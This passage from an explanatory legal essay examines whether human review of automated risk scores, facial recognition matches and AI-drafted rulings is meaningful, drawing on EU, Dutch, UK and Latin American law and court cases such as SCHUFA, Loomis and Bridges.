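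France has a stricter rule for its courts. Under Article 47 of its data protection act, a court decision that assesses someone's behaviour can't be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. This part of the article doesn't contain the word "solely", so a judge's signature alone wouldn't make such a decision lawful.

### Why one click is not enough

A decision that a person has signed can still count as "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Europe's data protection authorities state in joint guidelines that an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Otherwise, it could automate a decision completely and pay someone to click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture.

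The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applied this test to both Article 22 and Article 11 in a consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Its example is a fraud detection system that flags an unusually large amount because someone typed a comma in the wrong place. A human should recognise the mistake quickly. But the authority thought the decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider anything the software left out.

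Formal authority may not be enough either. In another of its examples, a manager receives an alert about a poorly performing employee and sees at once that the software has linked it to the wrong person. The manager may have every right to disagree on paper, but has never been told how to change anything in the system, so the alert remains.

The test is harder to apply when a reviewer has the authority, the training and a working "reject" button, but only a minute per case. The guidelines don't specify how much time a competent reviewer needs for the review to count as more than a token one.

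### The credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in court papers, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The company told her the score and outlined how it worked, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

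The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-634/21. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, the Dutch government explained that this applies even if a human takes the final decision.

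The Court was worried about a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the Court had treated the bank's refusal as the only decision, OQ couldn't have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't have supplied it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

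Credit scores could remain legal under the ruling, but SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions in Article 22. The German court still had to decide whether national law provided one.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken a similarly broad view a few months earlier, in rulings from April 2023. It classed several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including calculating a driver's "fraud probability score" and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

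### Would the ruling cover a police risk score?

Suppose a police force uses software to rate 1,000 men accused of domestic violence, and officers keep the software's rating in 950 cases, about the share reported for VioGén. One man rated high-risk receives regular police visits. He argues that the software made the decision and the officer only signed it.

He would have to show that producing the rating was itself a decision. The Dutch authorities have resisted reading "decision" broadly. In its advice on Article 22, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use software to select cases for human review without a specific law, provided that they first examine and address the risk of discrimination and then reassess it periodically. Dutch ministers repeated this in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. The selection may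 lead only to steps such as asking questions or gathering information, and any consequences for the person must wait for meaningful human intervention.

That advice was about the tax, benefits and customs authorities, but the same distinction would be useful in policing. If the man's rating only moves his file to the top of a detective's pile, it looks like case selection, but it looks much more like a decision if it triggers the visits, as VioGén's levels trigger compulsory protection measures.

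The man would also have to show that officers draw strongly on the rating. Keeping 95% of ratings resembles the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment, but the overall figure could be misleading. Suppose the software rated 100 of the 1,000 men as high-risk, and officers lowered 40 of those ratings but changed only ten of the other 900. They would still have kept 95% of all ratings, but only 60% of the high ones. A man rated high-risk would then have a weak argument, because in SCHUFA it was low scores that led to refusal in almost all cases.

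Even a 95% rate for high ratings wouldn't prove statistically that the ratings influenced decisions, but a claimant might still persuade a judge with evidence of this kind. The Court of Justice accepted a finding about what banks usually did and didn't ask for an experiment with and without the score.

The last condition is that the decision has an adverse legal effect or significantly affects the person. Repeated police visits would probably meet it. A woman whose low rating leaves her without patrols could also argue that the rating significantly affects her, although she has suffered no penalty.

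If the man won, the police might still be able to use the software, but Article 11 would require a law that authorises the automated decision and gives him at least the right to human intervention. A force that relied only on an internal instruction might have to ask the legislature for that authority, and legislators would then have to debate openly whether the software should make the decision.

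A rule like VioGén's, which lets officers raise a rating but never lower it, is a problem even without SCHUFA. An officer who thinks a rating is too high has no authority to change it, so the review fails the regulators' test in such cases. The police could answer that the officer had already influenced the rating by conducting the interview and filling in the form. This is reasonable, because the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that humans can intervene at several points before the final decision. It is less convincing if the officer could not record on the form what made the case unusual.

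### Arguments against extending SCHUFA to policing

SCHUFA was about private contracts and the GDPR, while the police score falls under Article 11. That difference alone is not much of an obstacle to applying SCHUFA to the police score, because both provisions concern a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", and the Dutch authority uses the same test of human involvement for both.

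The gap in protection is a better reason to distinguish the cases. OQ faced two companies, one that knew how the score worked and another that refused the loan. When a police force both rates a man and decides to visit him, he can direct his questions and complaints to one authority, so there is less need to treat the rating itself as a decision. It would be simpler to examine whether the officer had really considered the case.

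But the gap can return when the police send a score to a court. The judge who refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order near Seville cited her VioGén score. In such a case the judge may not know how the software weighted the answers, and the police can say that the judge decided. The judge is then in a similar position to the bank, and the police to SCHUFA. The cases still differ in important ways, because a judge has to give reasons, can hear the people involved and can ask for other evidence. Courts would also be reluctant to say that police software had made a judicial decision.

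There is also a practical objection. If officers' trust in a score made it legally risky to use, managers might encourage a few unnecessary overrides to lower the agreement rate, or return to unaided judgement. Neither would necessarily help victims or suspects. This is a good reason for a legislature to regulate such scores carefully, but it doesn't show that an officer who never examines them has made a decision.

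The case for applying SCHUFA is strongest when a score triggers a measure by itself, or when one authority calculates the score and another relies on it. The case is weak when the score only determines which files a human examines first.

### What the Dutch regulator asked about time

In the Dutch consultation document, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the review will be. It declined to name an ideal review time because this depends on the context. Instead, it said organisations should work out how long reviewers usually take, whether that suits the kind of decision, how many cases they review in a day, and whether they must complete a minimum number.

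These questions are easy to apply when someone has measured how long a proper review takes. In Los Angeles, law students took an average of 14.1 minutes to check a debt file, so a reviewer with seven hours for the work could check about 30 files a day. At the court's estimated four minutes per file, the same reviewer would finish 105. European law doesn't apply in Los Angeles, but a European regulator who found a daily quota of 105 similar files would have good reason to doubt that the reviews were meaningful.

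The authority also warned about targets and a culture of efficiency. It cited research on moderators who review posts that software has flagged on a large social network. The moderators typically had a few seconds for each post, and the researcher doubted that they could really be called decision-makers.

In *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the authority summarised comments on the draft from organisations, public bodies and academics. Several respondents asked what legal status the document would have. Some argued that software shouldn't present a reviewer with a finished decision, and that humans should be involved earlier. Others thought meaningful intervention was impossible if nobody could explain the system to the reviewer.

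Several respondents also asked how to avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole process. Mistakes often result from choices made higher up, such as which system to buy or how many cases to assign. Respondents feared that a reviewer's presence could make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. In an overloaded court or police force, a manager who sets an impossible quota can point to the official's signature when something goes wrong.

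The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to a summary by Digital Policy Alert (2025), a service that tracks regulation, the guidance requires manageable workloads and genuine authority to override, and requires organisations to monitor measures such as override rates. But the authority's own announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the guidance as practical help. The announcement mentions that time constraints can affect a decision, but gives no figure.

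The guidance also leaves open what counts as a "decision" and when a decision affects someone significantly. The authority said it would work on the second question later. For police risk scores, both questions can matter as much as the quality of the review, as the Dutch debate about case selection shows.

### What changed in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept versions of both European rules after Brexit, then rewrote them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions on automated decisions have been in force since 5 February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which was previously only a regulator's interpretation. Anyone assessing that involvement must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes using software to predict a person's behaviour.

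Parliament made the test of human involvement more explicit but allowed much more automation.

| Kind of processing | Solely automated significant decisions before the change | Since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General, including civil courts and most companies | Prohibited unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent | Generally allowed with safeguards, but tightly restricted if they use sensitive data |
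| Police and other law enforcement | Prohibited unless required or authorised by law | Generally allowed with safeguards, but decisions using sensitive data need explicit consent or must be required or authorised by law |

The safeguards require the organisation to tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Sensitive data in policing includes biometric data used to identify someone, so the tighter restriction matters for facial recognition. A risk score based on previous arrests and missed court dates would often fall outside that restriction.

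Police can withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect may therefore never learn that software made a decision, and has to trust that an officer later reviewed it properly.

Before 2026, if a British officer signed a decision without looking at it, a finding that nobody had been meaningfully involved could make the decision unlawful unless legislation authorised it. Now the police may often be allowed to automate the decision, and their main breach would be failing to provide the required safeguards. But a force still has an incentive to say that an officer decided, because it then doesn't have to provide those safeguards.

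SCHUFA came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts, although they may take it into account. They could reach a similar result when an official relies heavily on a score, because of the duty to consider profiling. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. Ministers could set a minimum review time for a particular kind of decision this way, but the Act itself contains none. The ICO's draft guidance comes closer to dealing with overload by requiring a human to assess each decision.

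### The AI Act regulates the tool as well

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers many systems even when a human actually makes the final decision. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. The high-risk areas listed in Annex III include law enforcement and the administration of justice, according to *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a Legal 500 article.

For the police, the list includes tools that assess a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during an investigation. It separately includes remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a security camera to a database. For courts, it includes tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Software that drafts a reasoned ruling would usually fit this description, but software that only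 schedules hearings would not. The list does not mention writing police reports, so a program such as Draft One might not be subject to the high-risk duties unless it also did something listed, such as evaluating evidence.

Older risk tools may fall outside the Act for a different reason: its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by humans. A simple scorecard might therefore be excluded even if officers follow every result. VioGén uses fixed rules, so its status could depend on how its designers derived them. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

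The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists individual crime prediction among the practices prohibited since February 2025. The ban, in Article 5, covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

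This division of duties makes sense for an overloaded police force. The developer can provide a clear "reject" button, but only the force can give officers enough time to decide whether to press it. The "support" required by Article 26 could reasonably include that time, although the article doesn't specify this.

### Two people for a facial match

The EU AI Act's most specific oversight rule is Article 14(5), on remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate, including for work where a false match can lead to an arrest.

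A second reviewer helps only if the two work independently. If each would miss 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would miss 16%. But if the second reviewer trusts the first, the pair would still miss 40%, and the check would have used twice as much staff time. A busy force would be tempted to let the second reviewer rely on the first, or to argue that two checks are disproportionate.

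Even two careful reviewers may not prevent a wrongful arrest. In the case of Robert Williams in Detroit, both would have compared his licence photograph with the same blurred image. They might have agreed that the faces looked alike without learning where he was when the theft happened. Article 26 also prohibits police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match from a search of recorded images. This comes closer to requiring other evidence, but again leaves open how much else an officer must consider before "solely" no longer applies.

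### A right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not require a decision to be solely automated. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A defendant could therefore ask how a risk score contributed without first proving that the judge had failed to think about it.

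National or EU law can restrict this right, and police will often have reasons for secrecy. An explanation may also lack detail if nobody recorded how the official used the score. But having to describe the software's role could make it harder for officials to hide that they approved a decision without reading it, especially if someone can compare their account with the system's logs.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

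The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons. It did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain individual crime predictions | 2 February 2025 |
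| General start date of the Act, which includes Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk police and court systems, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

An "older" system is any system placed on the market or put into use before 2 December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that. The grace period applies to the type and model, so a police force could buy a new copy in 2029 and still wait until August 2030, as long as the developer first sold that model before the cutoff and had not significantly changed its design since.

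The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed to December 2027. The grace period also exempts the operators of older systems from the Act more generally. Someone who asks for an explanation of a police risk score today would therefore probably have a better chance under data protection law.

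The Omnibus also softened an existing duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 sets a stricter requirement that reviewers of high-risk systems be competent and trained, but police forces and courts don't have to meet it yet.

The data protection rules still apply during the delay. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms that the AI Act generally doesn't affect the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive. A police force can't defend an unexamined automated decision in 2026 on the grounds that its software has until 2030 to comply with the AI Act.

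### No minimum time and no maximum caseload

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. The test under Article 22, Article 11 and the British Act is whether a human was meaningfully involved, and under the AI Act it is whether reviewers have the competence, authority and support they need. A court could decide that an impossible caseload fails any of these standards, but only on the facts of the case.

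The nearest thing to a limit is in a voluntary document. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Its items include whether operators have a maximum workload quota for each shift, whether they can do oversight without having other tasks at the same time, and whether the institution requires breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions. The EDPS did not suggest a number for the quota, and wrote that the checklist is not a formal test of compliance. The checklist is meant for EU institutions, so national courts and police forces would have to choose to use it.

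A single minimum review time for every decision would be a poor rule. A reviewer may need ten seconds for a clear photograph of a driver holding a phone and an hour for a disputed ruling. The rule could also encourage reviewers to leave a file open while they did something else.

The law could require each court or police force to measure how long a careful review tak, set a caseload that allows for it, and publish both figures. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, which could include a method for measuring review time and setting caseloads. Until someone sets a limit, a person who suspects that an official had no time to read the file will need to find out how many other files the official signed that day.

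## Can a person have a decision set aside because nobody checked the tool?

A defendant who thinks a judge signed a tool's output without reading it can ask a higher court to set the decision aside, under rules much older than data protection law. Appeal courts have overturned rulings that contained visible mistakes, such as invented precedents. They are more reluctant to overturn a decision only because the judge may not have checked the software. An Argentine court overturned one on that ground in October 2025, but a higher court reversed that ruling five months later.

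One older rule is the right to a decision by an independent judge. Latin American lawyers often call this the right to a "natural judge", meaning one the law designated in advance. In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli compared a Colombian and an Argentine ruling that used this principle to limit judges' use of AI. Judges must also give reasons, so that the losing side and an appeal court can test them.

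Someone with a legal power to decide generally can't delegate it. In the Argentine province of Chubut, for example, the code of criminal procedure invalidates judicial work that a judge delegates to junior staff. People are also entitled to see the evidence against them. Midpage's case summary *State v. Eric L. Loomis* cites a 1977 decision in which the US Supreme Court found a violation because a sentence relied on information the defendant had never seen and couldn't challenge.

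### A score among other reasons

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with several offences over a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to stealing a car. The judge refused him probation, partly because COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had rated him high-risk. Loomis could see his scores, but he argued that he couldn't challenge their accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. The SCHUFA case later raised a similar problem with credit scores.

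In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence without a dissent. Judges may consider a COMPAS report but can't use it to determine how severe a sentence should be, and they should explain that it was only one of many factors, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). The court also required the scores to come with written warnings about the tool's limitations, ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported.

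The sentence stood because the trial judge had given other reasons for it. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a page from the company that sells COMPAS, explains that independent factors supported the scores, so the scores were not the deciding factor in whether Loomis could safely stay in the community. The trial judge also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

A judge can easily comply with this rule on paper. Almost every sentencing decision involves other factors, such as the offence and the person's criminal record, and a risk tool usually calculates its score partly from that criminal record. A judge who started with the score and then looked for support would nearly always find some. Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with the result but wrote in a separate opinion that a judge who considers such a tool must set out on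 the record a meaningful process of reasoning about it. That would give an appeal court more to examine than a statement that the score was one factor among many.

### Two judges who used a chatbot

In 2022 a Colombian mother, whom the courts called Blanca to protect her son's identity, took a health insurer to court. It had charged fees for her autistic son's care, and she couldn't afford to take him to therapy. She won, and the judge who reviewed the ruling in January 2023 upheld it. That judge also asked ChatGPT legal questions about the case and copied the questions and answers into the judgment.

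In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court concluded that the judge, not ChatGPT, had decided the case. The judge's ruling set out the judge's position, the relevant law and precedent, and a solution to the case before introducing the questions to ChatGPT. The Court therefore found no violation of due process, although it thought the judge had not been fully transparent or responsible. It also set out twelve principles for judges, including human control and verification, and gave the judiciary's governing council four months to publish guidance.

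The order of the paragraphs is weak evidence of the order in which the judge thought, since a judge could easily consult ChatGPT first and put its answers at the end. But the Court could at least examine the questions and answers, because the judge had included them.

In June 2025 a judge in Chubut convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, without disclosing any use of an AI tool. The man's lawyer appealed, objecting to security camera recordings and to an expert's comparison of the man in them with the defendant. The appeal judges found this line, in Spanish, just above the part of the judgment that dealt with these objections: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

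In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial, although the defence had not raised the judge's use of AI. The appeal judges couldn't trace the reasoning because they didn't know which chatbot the trial judge had used or what he or she had asked it. They thought the trial judge had probably delegated the decision on the two most important pieces of evidence, and had at least supervised the software badly. They admitted that they would never have discovered the use of AI without the stray line.

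Prosecutors challenged the annulment, and in March 2026 Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, reversed it in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court confirmed that the province's rules on AI are binding and that human control must be real, critical and complete before the judge issues a ruling. But a breach invalidates a judgment only if it seriously violates a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The court reasoned that an inability to reconstruct how a judge wrote a ruling doesn't prove that software replaced the judge's own thinking. Deliberation is secret, so judges don't have to account for the materials they used. A new appeal panel would have to consider the defence's original objections.

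There is a good argument for this approach. Judges have always used textbooks, clerks and old rulings without listing them, and an appeal court can still test whether the stated reasons are logical and fit the evidence. If the recordings didn't support the conviction, the new panel could overturn it no matter how the judge had written the ruling. But the approach makes the duty of human control very hard for a defendant to enforce. A chatbot's message in the judgment was not enough here, and few defendants will find a clearer sign of careless supervision.

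A criminal appeal court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, took a similar approach when a lawyer left fragments of a chatbot conversation in an appeal. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the court held that using AI does not in itself void a document, and that the consequences depend on the arguments and on whether anyone was harmed.

### Orders that the parties wrote

Judges also sign documents that lawyers in the case drafted, and these can contain a chatbot's mistakes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) points out that some trial courts commonly ask a party to draft the court's decision after a hearing.

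In San Diego, Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog called Kyra after his partnership with Leslie Munoz ended. Munoz's side relied on two precedents that did not exist, one from an article on Reddit and the other apparently from AI. A court commissioner rejected Torres's request and told his lawyer to prepare the written order. The lawyer included both fake cases, and the commissioner signed the order.

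The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the appeal court's opinion of March 2026, usually known as *Campos and Munoz*. The judges held that a court abuses its discretion if it relies materially on fictional cases, even if real law could have led to the same result. They still upheld the order, because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and had not objected before the commissioner signed it. They ordered Munoz's lawyer to pay $5,000 for continuing to cite the fictional cases on appeal.

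The appeal judges later added a note about a gap in California's rules, which appeared to require verification of AI material only from judges and court staff who used AI themselves. They considered it equally important to check citations in orders that lawyers had drafted. Barmann (2026), in *Don't sign blind*, took the case to mean that judges now share responsibility with lawyers for making sure the law they rely on is real.

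The California Court of Appeal reached a different result in *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026). A mother had asked for an order to protect her son from his father. After a four-day hearing, the father's lawyer filed a brief that cited a non-existent case and misstated the legal definition of abuse. The mother's lawyer pointed out both errors. The trial judge then copied the passage into the ruling almost word for word, including a missing space after a section symbol. The appeal court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a new judge.

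The appeal judges did not establish whether AI had invented the case, but the decision gives an example of convincing proof. The mother had an identical text to compare with the ruling and a record of her lawyer's warning. But the opinion is unpublished, so California's rules generally prevent lawyers from citing it as precedent.

### Proving that nobody looked

A defendant usually can't make that comparison with an internal risk report or a draft from the court's own software. The file contains the final decision and a signature, and appeal courts presume the decision is correct. In *Campos and Munoz*, Torres also wanted the appeal court to adopt a new test for custody of pets. The judges refused to consider this because he had not supplied a transcript or agreed summary of the hearing.

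They also noted that a trial judge does not have to mention every relevant piece of evidence. This is reasonable, because rulings would otherwise be far too long. But it means that a ruling based on a draft that left out a witness will look the same as a ruling by a judge who considered the witness unimportant. Similarly, a defendant in Wisconsin who claims that a sentence relied on an improper factor must show that it did.

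Statistics about a tool rarely settle an individual case. In the Dane County trial, the printout raised the rate of cash bail from 43% to 52% among people for whom the tool recommended it. If the printout never made the commissioner more lenient towards these people, about one in six of those who had to pay (nine out of every 52) would not have had to without it. The tool clearly affected some of them, but any one of them would probably have had to pay anyway.

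Better evidence sometimes turns up by accident, as in Cali, Colombia, where the defence in a sexual offences case found a signed draft conviction in the digital file before the trial had ended. The draft contained an analysis of the testimony and an 18-year sentence. The trial court said that it was not a final decision and that someone had uploaded it by mistake. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that Colombia's Supreme Court found signs of generative AI in the draft and moved the case to another judge, without invalidating the earlier stages of the trial. The timing probably mattered more than the software, since a conviction handwritten before the trial ended would have raised the same doubts about the judge's impartiality.

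When courts must give reasons, those reasons are also weaker evidence than they once were that a person read the file. A judge or clerk used to have to write every page, but software can now produce detailed reasons in seconds. In California, the losing party in a trial without a jury can ask for a "statement of decision", which explains the facts and law behind the ruling. The trial judge in *Contreras* never answered such a request, which was another reason for the reversal. But the law lets a judge ask one of the parties to prepare the statement, so the judge may not have drafted it.

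### Which records would help?

A defendant first needs to know that a tool was involved and what it produced. When software drafts a ruling, the most useful additional record would be its unedited text. An appeal court could then make the same comparison as in *Contreras*. A close match with a good draft would prove little, but a ruling that repeated an error after a lawyer had pointed it out would be strong evidence that nobody had checked.

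Records of how long a judge had a file open would help in extreme cases. Utah's warrant system already keeps them, so collecting the data is not difficult. If a long file was open for only 40 seconds, the person affected would have good reason to ask questions. The judge might have an innocent explanation, such as having read a paper copy, but the number of decisions the judge signed that day would be harder to explain. For a risk score, a defendant would also want the answers used to produce it and the rate at which officials override similar scores. Courts and police forces rarely disclose such records to the people affected.

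Chubut's highest court would probably object that this interferes with judges' independence. That objection is strong against publishing how long a judge spent on each page, but weaker against disclosing text that software wrote. Police officers could not rely on it in the same way. A court could limit the burden by ordering disclosure only when a party has found a specific sign of neglect, and by letting only the appeal judges see the viewing times. A party who had found no such sign would still get nothing, so the duty to say that a tool was used should apply in every case.

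Even if a person proves that nobody checked the tool, a court may ask whether that made any difference to the decision. Mixon argued in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* for automatic reversal whenever a decision rests on fabricated legal authority, because an appeal court can't properly review it. People would then not have to prove harm, but some correct decisions would go back to courts that are already short of time. The judges in *Contreras* took a middle course and reversed because the errors had sufficiently undermined their confidence in the outcome.

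### Challenging the system instead of the decision

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, avoided the problem of proof by challenging South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, rather than an arrest. He said that police cameras had captured his face in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018.

The software checked the faces of people passing a camera against a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people. An officer reviewed each possible match before colleagues approached anyone. In one set of deployments, 208 of the software's 290 alerts were wrong, so an officer who approved every alert would have picked out the wrong person 72% of the time.

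In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the officer's check was not enough, although a lower court had called it an important failsafe. The judges pointed out that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers. British public authorities have a duty to consider whether their policies might lead to discrimination, and they can't delegate it. The force had never found out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought this was understandable but did not excuse the police.

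The Court of Appeal had other reasons for finding the police's use of the software unlawful. One was the lack of clear guidance on whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras, as Biometric Update's *Live biometric facial recognition use by South Wales Police ruled unlawful* explains.

Bridges won without having to prove that any officer had failed to look at a match. However, the judges only declared that the police had acted unlawfully, which both sides had agreed was a sufficient remedy. They did not overturn anyone's arrest or ban the software. Anyone the police had stopped because of a false match would have needed to bring a separate claim quickly. Within 24 hours, the force deleted images that had triggered an alert, and after 31 days it deleted the match reports, which protected people's privacy but also removed evidence.

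### Small fines and default judgments

Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, supported Bridges. Most people with a small fine or an old debt have no such help, and paying for a challenge themselves may not make sense. Suppose courts wrongly order 1,000 people to pay $300 each, and a challenge costs $200 in fees and lost wages and succeeds one time in three. Each person would spend $200 for an average gain of $100, so it would be sensible to give up. If they all did, they would lose $300,000 in total. The same problem arises whenever a challenge costs a lot compared with the amount at stake.

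Default judgments are even harder to challenge because the defendant may not know about the case. Someone who learns of a judgment when money is taken from their wages must first persuade a court to reopen the case. *Campos and Munoz* shows that much can depend on objecting before the judge signs, and a defendant who never took part will not have done so.

People without a lawyer can now use AI to write a challenge, but they take a risk if they can't check its work. In August 2026 a California appeal court ordered a married couple who had represented themselves to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal because they had relied on non-existent authorities and fabricated quotations (California Courts Newsroom, *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations*, 2026). Courts have good reason to discourage this, because somebody has to check every citation, but penalties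 also make appealing riskier for people who can't afford a lawyer.

In some small cases, a person can contest the decision without proving that nobody reviewed the evidence. A driver accused of using a phone, for example, can dispute what the photograph shows. A debtor will find it harder to contest a decision if the mistake is on page 40 of a file that only the creditor and the court have seen.

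Appeal judges therefore hear about very few of the errors in high-volume courts, and they develop rules from unusual cases, such as a dispute over a dog in which both sides had lawyers.

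## What keeps human review real when time is short?

Appeal courts see few of the errors in high-volume cases, so the people who sign the decisions have to catch most of them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that people are bad at catching errors, and that laws that rely on them to do so can make matters worse.

### The case against oversight rules

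Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how governments should use algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised that officials could use discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely.

A government usually buys a prediction tool because it expects the tool to predict better than its staff. It then asks the same staff to find the tool's mistakes, which can be harder than making the predictions themselves. Green cited experiments in which people followed wrong advice, rejected good advice, and did no better when they were given an explanation. In real police work, officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

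If reviewers can't catch the errors, a rule requiring one gives the public false reassurance. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief said facial recognition had not failed and blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the software companies had chosen to put the system into use, Green held them more responsible than the officers.

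Green also found a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. The court accepted the COMPAS score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it, but there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence.

Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that its staff can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, initially with lay people and then with the officials who would use the tool. An agency that couldn't show that the tool improved its staff's decisions couldn't use it. Second, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the City Council's approval.

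Sterz and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They saw the purpose of oversight as reducing risk, which a reviewer can do without catching every error. In their account, the reviewer must be able to intervene, have the relevant information, be free to act on their own judgement, and intend to do the job properly. If they are right, many of the failures that Green described may show only that agencies rarely meet these conditions. An overloaded court may not meet them either, since a reviewer with four minutes has too little time to use the information available.

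The evidence on both sides is also rather artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and that research on real workplaces is only beginning. Professionals may do better than Green feared. Green acknowledged that staff at the Allegheny child welfare hotline noticed many wrong scores, but a court can't assume that its own staff will do as well.

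A fair test would also examine the process the tool would replace. In one audit sample, the court in Los Angeles, working without any software, missed all six barred debt claims. If agencies have to prove that assisted review works but never have to test unassisted review, they may keep a bad process because nobody has measured it.

### An assistant that shows its evidence

Worledge and colleagues ran roughly the kind of experiment Green wanted. They built a "Default Assistant" for the Los Angeles court and tested whether people made better decisions with it.

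The assistant converts the scanned papers into text and divides them by page. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages, and a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out the relevant quotes and tables. The software discards any it can't find in the original file. The model then answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the evidence. A reviewer who follows a link sees the original page, usually with the passage highlighted.

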